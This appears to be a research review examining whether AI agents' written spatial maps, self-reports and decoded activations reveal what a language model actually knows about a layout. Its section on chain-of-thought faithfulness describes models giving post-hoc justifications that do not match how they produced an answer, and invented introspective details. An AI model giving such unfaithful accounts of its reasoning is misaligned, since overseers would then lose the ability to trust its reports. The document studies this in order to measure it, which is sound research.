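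The same idea works for written maps. The researcher stops an episode, makes many copies of the conversation, requests a map in some copies and asks the layout questions in others. As in the evacuation test, nothing from the copies returns to the original run, so the agent never sees its map and the map cannot influence the answers. A program then answers every question as if the model's map were correct. The test with the true map showed that a map contains the information needed to do this.

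The informative questions are those to which the map implies a wrong answer. Take the doorway question again, with the chair at (1, 0) on the map:

| Model's direct answer | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| "front-slight-left", as the map implies | The map and the answer share an error |
| "front-left", which is correct | The model can use information that it did not write on the map |
| "front-right" | The answer is wrong for some other reason |

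The second row would be direct evidence of an externalization gap, and its frequency would measure the size of the gap. The first row needs a baseline, because a wrong answer is often close to the right one whatever its cause. One baseline is a different model's map of the same scene, with an error of similar size for the same object. Suppose a model answers 120 of these questions wrongly. If 70 of its errors match its own map and only 35 match the other model's, its map provides specific information about how it answers. If the numbers are 40 and 35, the matches show little more than that the objects are hard to place.

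The map and the answers can still match because the model misread the same picture both times. To exclude that, the researcher can test only objects that the model places correctly on its local map but wrongly on its global one. For these objects, the model read the picture correctly and made the error while combining views. If its answers contain the same error, they probably depend on the same way of combining views.

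Another check is to delete evidence. *AnswerMap* (2026) does this with maps of where in an image a model takes an object to be. If the model's answer depends on the region the map picks out, removing that region should change a correct answer more often than removing a random region of equal size. For an exploring agent, the researcher would delete the one observation that establishes the chair's position from some copies of the agent's record, and an unrelated observation of the same length from others. If the first deletion moves the chair on the map but doesn't change the answers, the map and the answers draw on different evidence.

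The researcher should repeat these tests with several formats, such as coordinates, a grid drawn in symbols, and sentences about pairs of objects. An error that appears in only one format probably comes from that format. If the sentences about pairs predict the model's wrong answers better than the coordinates do, the model's knowledge is more likely to resemble a labelled graph, and some of the poor map scores would come from converting it to coordinates.

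## What research on verbal self-reports implies for written maps

A researcher can mark a model's answer to "Where is the chair?" by looking up the chair's coordinates in the simulator. But "What do you believe about the chair?" is a question about the model rather than the world, so to mark the answer, the researcher would have to know what the model believed before anyone asked.

Zhang and colleagues write that they prompt the model "to reveal its internal spatial belief", but they ask it for a JSON map of the objects the agent has observed. In a separate question, they tell the model to treat its starting position as (0, 0), facing north, and to report the coordinates of the listed objects. A model can answer both requests by working from the information it has been given, without examining its own state. The map becomes a self-report only when a researcher takes it as evidence of what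 the model already believed.

A self-report is accurate if it matches the state of whoever gives it, whereas an exam answer has to match the world. If the chair is at (2, 0) but the model believes it is at (1, 0), writing (1, 0) reports the belief accurately but gets the chair's position wrong. If the model writes (2, 0) by mistake, the entry is scored as correct even though it misreports the belief.

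### What people can report about their own thinking

Psychologists have argued for decades about how far to trust people's accounts of their own thinking. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People are sometimes unaware of something that influenced their response, of the response itself, or of the connection between the two. For example, a visitor might turn left because the left corridor is brighter, but say they remembered the way. According to Nisbett and Wilson, people fill such gaps with a plausible theory of why someone would act like that.

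Nisbett and Wilson questioned people's reports about their mental processes. *Telling More Than We Can Know* cites the psychologist George Mandler, who wrote that in most such cases "only the products of cognitive and mental processes are available". In a written map, the chair's position is the product of a process, such as combining two sightings of it. Their doubts therefore apply much more to a model's answer to "Why did you put the chair at (2, 0)?" than to the coordinates. A model might place the chair correctly by copying the entry from its previous map, but falsely explain that it compared the two sightings.

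*Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* (Hurlburt, 1990) presents the dispute between Nisbett and Wilson and their critics Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon as typical of the polarised positions on introspection. Ericsson and Simon argued in 1980 that the value of a verbal report depends on what the person has to do to give it. Saying aloud the words already in one's head hardly disturbs the task. Putting an image into words takes longer but need not change the course of the person's thinking. Explaining or inferring something requires new thinking, which can change both the report and the task. Reports given afterwards also depend on memory, so people may forget steps or invent them.

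A map request can involve any of these kinds of work. The table shows what a model might have to do when the agent stands in the doorway at (0, 3), faces south and sees the chair again.

| Request | Answer for the chair | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last observation | "front-left", "mid" | Copying two labels |
| Write the local map | (−2, 3) | Turning the labels into coordinates and choosing among three cells that fit |
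| Write the global map | (2, 0) | The same, then converting to the fixed frame |

For an agent at (X, Y) facing south, an object x units to its right and y units ahead is at (X − x, Y − y) on the global map. The chair is therefore at (0 + 2, 3 − 3), or (2, 0). If the model has not already done this calculation, it must do so to write the global map, and Ericsson and Simon thought this kind of inference could disturb a task. A model that already keeps objects in a fixed frame can write the global map directly but must convert positions to write the local one. Which map is closer to a simple report therefore depends on how the model represents space, which is what the researcher is trying to find out.

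Requesting the map on a discarded copy of the conversation keeps the request from affecting the agent's later steps, but the model may still work out a position while writing the map that it did not have before. This is easier for the model than for a person, who may have forgotten the first room, because the model can reread every observation still in its context.

### Whether the stated reasoning explains the map

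Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Someone who finds a chair in the wrong place on a model's map may look for the mistake in that reasoning. This only works if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that the written steps correspond to the process that produced the answer.

Because that process is hard to observe, researchers often look for contradictions in what the model writes. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and support it with a different argument each time. For a map, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether the chair is east of the lamp and when asked whether the lamp is east of the chair. If it supports each answer with a calculation, at least one of the calculations is probably a justification for an answer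 it would have given anyway. The paper found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful.

Researchers can also change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes with it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study that did this with Claude models by cutting their reasoning short, inserting mistakes into it and paraphrasing it. In the doorway case, a researcher could change "I am facing south" to "I am facing north". If the chair's entry then changes from (2, 0) to (−2, 6), it depends on that sentence. If it stays at (2, 0), the model either corrected for the mistake or got the position some other way.

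This research doesn't provide an error rate for written maps. *Lie to Me* reports that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. One study it reviews found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but it tested only whether they acknowledged following a user's hint on a multiple-choice exam. Reasoning can also be faithful in what it includes but omit an important factor.

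Unfaithful reasoning affects any diagnosis that relies on the model's own account of its mistake, such as "I lost track of my heading", but not the map's score, because the scoring program reads only the coordinates.

### Reports that an outsider could give just as well

In philosophy, privileged access means knowing one's own mental states in a way that others cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an example, since people know they are hungry without having to watch their own behavior. Researchers disagree about whether a language model's self-report must meet this standard to count as introspection.

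*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition without this requirement, under which a report counts as introspection if it accurately describes an internal state that helped to cause it. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that this definition would include a patient who reads a thermometer and concludes that they have a fever. They propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

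Song and colleagues tested whether models can tell their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is. Four models from OpenAI and Google wrote factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs, which are creatures from a video game. The researchers varied the temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and ran each combination three times. Each model then said whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting was. They did no better than chance at telling low settings (up to 0.5) from high ones (1.5 and above), and they judged their own sentences no more accurately than other models did.

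Temperature is an unusually hard test, though, because the software applies it after the model has calculated its scores for the next word. The only trace of it available to the model may be the words it helped to select. The result is good evidence that a plausible self-report can rest entirely on visible clues, but much weaker evidence about states the model does compute, such as a chair's position.

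A map can be scored as an exam answer whether or not the model has privileged access to its own beliefs. A second model that reads the same log may write an equally good map and deserve the same score. Privileged access becomes relevant when a researcher claims that GPT-5.2's map reveals what GPT-5.2 believes. To test that claim, the second model could predict what GPT-5.2 will write, including its mistakes. If these predictions are as accurate as GPT-5.2's own answers to "Where would you put the chair?", those answers can be explained without privileged access.

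Whether models have such access without special training is unresolved. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But Song and colleagues point out that this result involved fine-tuning. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) takes no position on whether models have this access without fine-tuning, but suggests testing for it by training a separate model to predict the first one's responses.

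### Reports that follow a change inside the model

A more direct test is to change something inside the model and see whether the report changes too. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Claude models made by Anthropic, where he works. He recorded a model's activations when he asked it to talk about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average for other words to get a representation of the concept. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into it, added this representation to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

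At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before it mentioned the word, because otherwise the model could have inferred the thought from its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect one, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%. The same injections did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a general tendency to agree.

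The ability was unreliable and depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, the model seemed to recognise the concept in just 2 of 50 trials. It also added details it may have made up, such as that a thought felt "overly intense". A correct answer to a specific question therefore doesn't show that the rest of the reply is accurate.

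Another of Lindsey's experiments bears on whether a model can use its earlier internal states to answer a later request. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intended if he had also injected the concept of bread into its activations before that word. The text was the same in both cases, so the model must have drawn on its earlier activations. When asked for a map, a model might likewise use positions it computed several steps earlier, as well as the words in the transcript.

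Lindsey sets four requirements for an introspective report: it must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, that dependence must not run through the model's earlier output, and the model must represent the state as its own. A map needs to meet only some of these to be useful. A chair position copied from the previous map may be correct, but it fails the third requirement. The fourth is unnecessary, because a model can write down where the chair is without representing that it has a belief about the chair. Researchers could test whether a map depends on an internal position by altering that position in the activations and checking whether the written entry changes.

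### Which internal information a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* addresses why a model can report only some of its internal information (Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models*, 2026, summarises the paper for a general audience). For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated the direction in the activations that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to write that word, now or later. They define an activation's J-space component as the part that a small number of these directions can reproduce.

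The J-space component makes up only 6–7% of the variance in the representation of a typical concept, but it has most of the influence on what the model reports. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers replaced part of the chosen item's representation with the matching part of another item's. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the J-space component, and in 5% when they swapped everything else at equal strength.

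The researchers looked for directions that lead to words, so some effect on reports was expected. More surprisingly, the same directions also affect reasoning that the model never writes down. Completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires an unwritten intermediate step, identifying the animal as a spider. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 such prompts, swapping the J-space component of the unwritten step changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%.

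The experiment closest to testing a spatial belief involved the width of a line of text. When the model continued a passage with regular line breaks, it broke its own lines at about the right width, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. Changing counts in the forties to counts in the sixties in the J-space did not affect the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear. The model answered 46 for one passage, and the same change turned its answer into 65. Across 11 passages, the model performed both tasks correctly nearly every time.

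The model was evidently tracking the width all along, but only put it in a reportable form when it had to report it. A model that controls an exploring agent could similarly use the agent's distance from a door to choose a step without having that distance ready as a number. If later asked for a map, the model might put into words what it already knew, even though it had not worked out the coordinates beforehand.

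These results may not apply to maps, for two reasons. Swapping number words often failed to change the model's answers, while swapping countries usually worked, and a JSON map consists largely of numbers. The method also shows which concepts are active but not how the model connects them. If "chair", "lamp" and "east" are all active, a researcher still doesn't know which object is east of the other.

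These experiments support moderate trust in written maps. Some reports depend on internal states, and a report can be useful even if it leaves out most of what the model computes. Correct entries are particularly informative when they are hard to guess. A model guessing the cells of 12 objects on a 20 × 20 grid would place an average of 0.03 objects correctly, so eight exact positions are overwhelming evidence that it had access to the information. Three correct headings out of 12 are no evidence, because guessing would produce that many on average. A wrong or missing entry is harder to interpret, since the model may have lacked the knowledge or only failed to report it.

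### Four failures that a map can hide

Suppose the model leaves the lamp off its map, but sends the agent straight to (2, 1) from several starting points when told to fetch it. The model then has knowledge that its map does not express, and scoring the map would wrongly suggest that it never saw the lamp or forgot it. A model may omit an object because it is unsure of the position or because it stops listing too soon, so the researcher can check by asking for the lamp by name. Zhang and colleagues found that models answered slightly worse after writing a map. Such omissions may partly explain this result, though there are other possible explanations.

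A map can be entirely correct even if the model constructs it only when asked. Suppose the agent saw the chair from its starting point and a table from the next room, and the model never related the two. When asked for a map after the route is finished, the model works out (2, 0) for the chair and (2, 6) for the table. The researcher may conclude that the model knew they were six units apart and took this into account when it chose its route, but it had not yet worked out their positions at that point.

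A researcher can compare maps the model writes immediately with maps it writes after a long chain of thought. If the table is in the right place only after the model has reasoned in writing, the model probably worked out the table's position during the request. A correct immediate map doesn't rule this out, because models can also calculate without writing out the steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found that when Claude Opus 4.5 solved (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, the intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49 became prominent at successively later layers.

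An error in expression can spoil a map even when the model knows the layout. Many image formats count rows from the top down, so a model might write the door at (0, −3) instead of (0, 3), and the lamp at (2, −1) instead of (2, 1). The chair at (2, 0) would be unaffected. This mirror image suggests that the model used the wrong convention for the y-axis, since a mistake about the agent's initial heading could only rotate the map. The researcher can confirm this by asking the model in words whether the door is north or south of the start. A program can also try all eight combinations of quarter turns and mirroring on the whole map and check whether one removes most of the error.

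A written map shows false confidence when its format can't record uncertainty. After the first sighting, the chair is equally likely to be in either of two cells, but its entry looks as certain as one for an object that the model has located exactly. A better format would let the model list both cells with a probability for each. The researcher could then use the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct cell, 0 for the others). Lower scores are better, and the model would score better on average by reporting its uncertainty. Stating 50% for each cell always scores 0.5, while naming one cell with certainty scores 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong, for an average of 1.

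The stated probabilities are also verbal reports, and a model may write "50%" out of habit. If the probabilities are accurate, about half of the cells it rates at 50% should be correct over many objects. A model could pass this check without examining its own uncertainty, because anyone who reads "front" and "near" in the transcript can work out that two cells remain.

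## Reading spatial information from a model's activations

A researcher can use an activation probe to look for the chair's position in numbers the model has already computed, instead of asking the model where the chair is.

### Building and testing a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has the chair's position available when the agent reaches the doorway. The procedure has four steps:

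1. Run the model on logs from thousands of generated layouts, stop each log when the agent reaches the doorway, and record the activations at a chosen layer and token. In gpt-oss-20b, each token has 2,880 numbers per layer.
2. Look up the chair's true coordinates in the simulator and attach them to the recording as a label, such as (2, 0).
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the recording.
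4. Test the classifier on layouts that were not in the training set.

The last step guards against memorisation. The position probe that Okcu and colleagues trained takes 8,640 numbers as input. Even a linear version that chooses among their 39 cells would have about 337,000 weights, while their single grid has only 142 possible states, so the probe could memorise them. Testing on states left out of training only partly solves this. A state also includes whether the agent holds the key and whether the door is open, so most of the test cells also appeared in training with a different key or door status. Their test shows that the probe can identify familiar cells in one grid, but not that it would work in a new building.

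A linear probe gives each possible answer c the score

s_c = w_c · h + b_c

and picks the answer with the highest score. Here h is the list of recorded activations, w_c is a list of trained weights and b_c is a constant. A non-linear probe, usually a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), first computes intermediate values from h. It can find information in a more complicated form, but it may also do some of the reasoning itself. If the activations contain the agent's position and the labels "front" and "near", a flexible probe could calculate the chair's position even though the model never did.

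*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed also training a probe on random labels to measure how much it can learn on its own. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, the control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control task has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 97% is weak evidence about the model. Scores of 94% and 60% would be much stronger evidence. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than MLPs of similar accuracy.

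Low selectivity does not always mean that the probe learned the task itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on the control task, although other tests suggested it learned little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain nothing about the control task's random labels. If the activations identify the word, they also determine its label.

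For a spatial probe, the researcher can instead swap layouts between episodes, so that each recording is labeled with the object positions from a different building. A probe trained on these labels can only use general patterns, such as objects never being inside walls.

### Information that is present but not used

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that even a selective probe does not show that the model uses the information. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations. In activation patching, they copy in activations from another run, such as one in which the chair is at (5, 0). In steering, they add a direction associated with a particular answer.

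Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, steered ten open vision-language models that had to say which quarter of a picture contained a certain object. They averaged the activations for objects in each quarter and made this change at the object's name in the prompt:

h ← h + α(C_target − C_source)

C_source is the average for the quarter where the object is, C_target is the average for another quarter, and α sets the strength. Changes in the first layers barely affected the answer, even though earlier research had found spatial information there. Changes in middle or deep layers moved answers towards the target. The largest effect was in Janus-Pro-7B, where the target answer became 32.5 percentage points more frequent than with a random change of equal size.

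When the prompt told the models to think step by step, this effect nearly vanished in eight of the ten. However, Wang and Xu measured it right after the prompt, before the models would normally have answered. In three models they also measured it where the model gave its answer, and there the change raised the target's score.

When changing a model's activations has no effect, the result is difficult to interpret, because the model may hold the same information in several places. Okcu and colleagues could use activations near the end of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning to predict how strongly the model favoured one action over the others. But adding a direction associated with an action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, no more than a random direction did. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning worked in 20.8% of cases. Changing the text was far more effective.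 When the researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to it if it had given the action it originally took a probability below 0.7.

### Board games, cities and blind agents

An early success with this method came from the board game Othello. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without showing it a board. They could recover the state of the board from the model's activations, though they needed a non-linear probe, and changing those activations changed the moves it predicted. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that a linear probe works if it labels discs as "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, instead of black and white. A spatial probe could fail for the same reason if it looks for allocentric coordinates in a model that represents objects relative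 to the agent.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found linear representations of geography in language models trained on ordinary text. These representations encode facts learned in training, such as where cities are. When an agent explores a layout, however, the model has to construct a representation of it during the episode.

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) studied agents that had to do this. The agents learned, through reinforcement learning, to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. They were "blind", meaning they received only the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading. Their only record of the episode was a memory of 3,072 numbers, which a recurrent network updated at every step. The agents reached the goal 95% of the time in unfamiliar houses.

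A decoder could draw a rough floor plan from an agent's final memory. On average, the decoded and true walkable areas shared 32.5% of their combined area. The same method reached only 12.5% with the memory of an untrained network moved along the same paths. This control matters because houses resemble one another, so a decoder can guess part of the plan.

To test whether the memory was useful for navigation, Wijmans and colleagues trained a second agent that started with the first one's final memory and had to make the same trip. It took shortcuts, and its path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. Starting with an empty memory instead lowered efficiency by about 13 points, so the memory accounts for a little over half of the improvement.

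The agents also forgot some of their experience. The researchers trained decoders to recover where an agent had been up to 256 steps earlier, and found systematic errors for detours that loop back on themselves (excursions). They conclude that the agents remember mainly what matters for reaching the goal. If so, forgetting depended on how useful a place was as well as on how long ago the agent had visited it. A test that weights every place equally would count the forgotten excursions as lost knowledge, even if forgetting them did not affect how well the agent performed its task.

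Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of such maps in agents with a depth camera. An agent may therefore navigate well even if researchers cannot decode a map from its memory.

A failed probe is even weaker evidence of forgetting in a language model than in a recurrent network. A recurrent network has to fit everything it remembers into one memory. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, keeps activations for every token in its context and can use all of them later. If a probe finds nothing about the chair in the activations at the latest token, the information may still be available at the tokens where the agent saw it.

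Transformers can also combine a route into a map. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on random walks through 4 × 4 grids, in which each step revealed the name of one more cell. By layer 8 of 12, a linear probe recovered the cells' coordinates with an R² of about 0.93. The model could no longer complete longer loops when the researchers erased the activations for all earlier direction words, such as NORTH, at an early layer, but it completed every loop when they erased them at layer 8 or later. By layer 8, the model had evidently transferred the information it needed from the direction words to other activations. Similar models trained to find shortest paths depended on the direction words in every layer.

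The random-walk model also did not get steadily worse as walks grew longer. Its accuracy in predicting the next step fell from 100% after two or three steps to 71% after about 11, then rose above 96% after 30. But it was trained only on this task, on a million grids. In general-purpose models, *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found much weaker spatial information, with a peak R² of 0.37 to 0.40, and little overlap between the representations for different spatial tasks.

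### Maps decoded from gpt-oss-20b

The most detailed study of decoded maps in a language model agent is *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues. At every step, gpt-oss-20b received a full grid as text (7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells) and had to move towards a goal. The researchers recorded activations at layers 7, 15 and 23, from three tokens just before the model's reasoning and three just after it. Their probe took these activations and the coordinates of one cell, and predicted whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Repeating this for every cell produces a map.

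The MLP identified about 70% of cells correctly from activations taken before the reasoning, and 75.7% in 11 × 11 grids. These figures should be compared with a baseline that ignores the activations. If the outer ring of an 11 × 11 grid is always wall, as in the example grids in the prompts, a rule that labels the ring as wall and everything else as open would be right for 98% of the cells in an open grid and 72% in a typical maze with 49 floor cells. Unless the published score gives extra weight to rare cell types, it is weak evidence that the MLP decoded a map from the activations.

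The positions of the agent and the goal are better evidence. The probe predicted the exact cell less often as grids grew, but its top prediction was on average less than two steps from the correct cell even in 15 × 15 grids. If the agent is equally likely to be in any of the 169 inner cells, always predicting the middle cell would be off by 6.5 steps on average.

The maps often mark several neighbouring cells as "agent" or "goal". Arghal and colleagues interpret this as uncertainty in the model, but the extra labels could also come from how they trained the probe. They repeated rare cell types in the training data until all types were equally common. In an open 15 × 15 grid, one inner cell holds the agent and 167 are "open". If the evidence from the activations favours "agent" over "open" by two to one for a given cell, a probe trained on balanced data will label it "agent", although the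 real probability is about 1%.

A linear probe scored only 39.1% in 11 × 11 grids, and Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the environment non-linearly. That does not follow, because of how they combined the inputs. With x and y as the coordinates of the cell in question, the linear score for each cell type is

s_c = w_c · h + p_c x + q_c y + b_c

For a given grid, h is the same for every cell, so the scores change at a constant rate across the map. The cells predicted to be of each type must therefore form a single convex region. If two cells are predicted to be walls, every cell on the straight line between them must be too. Such a probe cannot predict a ring of walls around an open floor, whatever the activations contain.

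A fairer test would predict the agent's coordinates directly from h, or train a separate linear classifier for each cell. Arghal and colleagues did use linear probes on the activations to predict the distance to the goal. Before the reasoning, these probes explained about as much of the variation as the MLP (R² of 0.42 against 0.40), and after it they explained more (0.47 against 0.36). At least some spatial information in this model is therefore linear.

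### Whether the agent acts on the decoded map

Arghal and colleagues calculated the best moves on both the real and the decoded grid. The last column shows how many of the wrong moves would have been right if the decoded grid were the real one.

| Grid size | Moves right on the true grid (%) | Moves right on the decoded grid (%) | Wrong moves that the decoded grid explains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
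| 7 × 7 | 97.3 | 90.1 | 48.3 |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2 | 88.2 | 42.4 |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 64.5 |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 60.1 |

On average, 82.5% of moves are right on the decoded grid, and that grid explains 57.9% of the wrong ones. Arghal and colleagues also report an average agreement of 83.9%, which they define as the share of moves that are right on both grids. That share cannot exceed 82.5%, so they must have calculated the figure differently.

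The 57.9% figure also lacks a chance baseline. On an open floor with the goal diagonally ahead, two of the four moves are correct, so even an unrelated grid could explain up to half of the wrong moves. A map decoded from another episode, with errors of similar size, would be a suitable baseline.

Moves that are right on only one of the two grids are more informative. In the 7 × 7 grids, 8.6% of all moves are right only on the true grid and 1.3% only on the decoded one. In the 15 × 15 grids, the figures are 13.1% and 12.8%. These percentages are new calculations from the published rates. The decoded map therefore predicts the agent's moves no better than the true grid does, and in small grids much worse. The model must be using information that the probe misses but that is available in the prompt.

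Patching gave little further evidence that the model uses the decoded information. Arghal and colleagues copied in activations from runs in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. In 456 attempts at a single layer, the model's move never changed. It did change when they patched every layer at once, but only at the grid tokens or the token just before the move. Patching every layer at that last token doesn't show where the model keeps its map, because it copies the other run's final computation and so guarantees the other run's move.

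### Why the map fades during reasoning

After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded maps fell from 75% to 60%, and the probe found fewer of the agent and goal cells. Okcu and colleagues found the same pattern in their grid. The share of position guesses within one step of the correct cell fell from 95.5% to 60.8%, and accuracy on whether the agent held the key fell from 100% to 89.5%.

This loss happens within a single decision, when the agent has not moved and the full grid is still in the prompt, so it can't be evidence that knowledge degrades over an episode. The recordings also come from different tokens, and the later ones immediately precede the model's answer. Other information became easier to decode at these later tokens. A probe for the model's next move improved from 41.5% to 66.5%, and the MLP's average error for the distance to the goal fell from 3.2 to 2.7 steps. Arghal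 and colleagues suggest that reasoning reorganises the activations around the next move.

The model could also still describe its surroundings. Okcu and colleagues asked it about the current state at various points in its reasoning, and its answers were 82.8% correct before it chose a move and 83.0% correct afterwards. These percentages are not directly comparable with the probe results, because the questions were different and covered fewer decisions. But a researcher who relied only on the position probe could easily have concluded that the model no longer had information about where the agent was.

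A fully visible grid also cannot show whether a model integrates partial views, because a good decoded map may simply reflect the current text.

Arghal and colleagues did try grids in which the agent saw only nearby cells. gpt-oss-20b walked into walls, retraced its steps and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger OpenAI model, also retraced its steps and headed for dead ends. The researchers dropped this version because they could not tell whether the behavior came from a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness. Even this version would not have tested memory for the layout, since every cell the agent had seen stayed visible.

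### Decoded and stated answers in the same model

Other researchers have found correct spatial information in models that answer incorrectly. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) examined questions about pictures that seven models got wrong after the researchers added another spatial term to the possible answers. A linear probe, trained on different scenes that the models judged correctly, recovered the true relation with 99.8% accuracy. With shuffled labels, it did no better than chance. Misperception therefore did not cause the wrong answers. Each question concerned a single picture, so the result shows that an externalization gap can occur even when no time passes.

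*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) tested Emu3, a model trained on text and images, on 250 written lists of movements. A probe recovered the state at the end of the route from the model's activations with 90.4% accuracy, but the model answered only 12–18% of the same items correctly. A widely used set of yes-or-no questions about whether a route returns to its start also has 250 items. If these are the same questions, guessing would score about 50%, so the low score probably means that the model often failed to give a usable answer.

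*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that navigated 5 × 5 grids and saw only the four adjacent cells at each step. gpt-oss-20b reached the goal in 54.6% of episodes, and in 32.5% it went back and forth between the same cells at least once. A linear probe still recovered the observed part of the map with very high accuracy, so losing the layout does not seem to be why the agents revisited cells.

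Luo and colleagues also trained a linear probe to rank the four possible moves by the remaining distance to the goal. In 37.5% of states, the probe ranked the best move first but gpt-oss-20b chose a worse one. The comparison favours the probe, because it learned from 1,200 maps with the correct rankings and the model had no such training. Steering provides some independent evidence. When the researchers changed the activations to favour the move that the probe ranked first, gpt-oss-20b solved 64 of 100 new grids instead of 58, and Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model, solved 30 instead of 14.

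This study comes closest to probing a spatial belief during exploration, but it doesn't show whether the decoded map gets worse over time. Luo and colleagues write that cells the agent has seen "remain in memory", which could mean that each prompt lists them again. If so, the probe would need only the information in the current prompt. The researchers also did not ask the models to write a map, so their results cannot be compared with the stability scores from *Theory of Space*.

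### Following both maps through one episode

A decisive experiment would decode a map from the model's activations and ask the model to write one at every step of the same partially observed episode. It needs an open model and could use the text version of *Theory of Space* with a scripted program's log, as long as the log never repeats earlier observations.

At each step, the researcher records the activations, then asks the model for several maps in copies of the conversation that are discarded afterwards. The probe takes an object's name and predicts its position, both relative to the agent and in the fixed frame. *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses a similar design for video, where the probe must locate an object after the camera has turned away from it. The requested maps and the probe's map are scored by the same measure, for example the share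 of previously seen objects placed in the right cell, and the scores are plotted against the number of steps since the agent last saw the objects.

The researcher should also add the words "The chair is at" to another copy and make a second recording before the model writes a coordinate. A model may work out the chair's position only when the text calls for it. If the probe finds the position in the second recording but not in the first, the information was already available at the first recording, but not in a form or place that the probe could read.

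A probe trained on activations recorded one step after a sighting may lose accuracy when tested ten steps after it because the model represents the position differently by then, even if the information is intact. The training data should therefore contain equal numbers of short and long delays. If a probe trained only on long delays works well on new layouts, the information has survived.

A probe could also score well by learning what is typical at each step, for example that objects seen late in the log are usually far from the start. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for this by shuffling the true labels among recordings from the same position in a sequence. *Refit the Probe* (2026) instead gives each sequence the full series of labels from another sequence, which preserves how the labels change over time. In this experiment,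 that would mean pairing each building's recordings with the complete series of object positions from another building.

An advantage of the decoded map is that it does not depend on the random choice of words. The same model with the same input produces practically the same activations every time, so a decoded position does not change from one copy to the next. Written maps can. Comparing the two would help to separate random variation in writing from changes in the underlying information:

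| Decoded position as the delay grows | Written position as the delay grows | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | Stays accurate on average but varies between copies | Random variation in writing, with no lost knowledge |
| Stays accurate | Gets worse | The model retains the information but increasingly fails to write it down |
| Gets worse | Stays accurate | The model works out the position from earlier tokens when asked |
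| Gets worse | Gets worse | The model loses the information, or can no longer combine it |

Suppose the probe finds the right cell for 80% of objects one step after the last sighting and for 78% ten steps later, while the accuracy of the written maps falls from 75% to 50%. The model has then kept nearly everything the probe can detect, and the drop in map accuracy greatly overstates the loss. Now suppose both fall to 50%. If the probe still finds 80% of the positions in the second recording, made after "The chair is at", the information has survived, and the model probably fails later, when it writes a full map. If probe accuracy is also 50% in the second recording, the model has more likely lost the information, though it could still be in a form that the probe cannot read.

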